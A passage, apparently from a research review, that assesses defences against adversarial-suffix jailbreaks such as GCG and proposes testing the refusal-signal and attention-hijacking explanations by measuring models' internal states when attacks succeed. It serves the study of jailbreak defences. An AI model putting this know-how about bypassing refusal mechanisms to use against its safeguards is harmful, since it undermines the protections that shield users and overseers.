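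Latent adversarial training, Snare and the defence of Yu and colleagues were not among the twelve defences. The evidence for them, and for the defences based on the other accounts, comes mainly from their own developers, who used mostly standard attacks. Recovery training only partly stopped GCG. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested their suppression of the hijack on a chosen mix of prompts, which doesn't show how well it would work against suffixes optimised with the suppression in place.

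When an attack gets past a defence, researchers usually report only the success rate, although measuring the model's internal state would test the explanation better. Suppose a defence is meant to keep the refusal signal high, and a new suffix succeeds anyway. If the signal has fallen, the defence was incomplete and the refusal-signal account may still be right. If the signal is as high as for a plain refused request, the attack did not need to lower it, and the account can't explain that attack. Measuring attention to the request in the same way would test the hijacking account.
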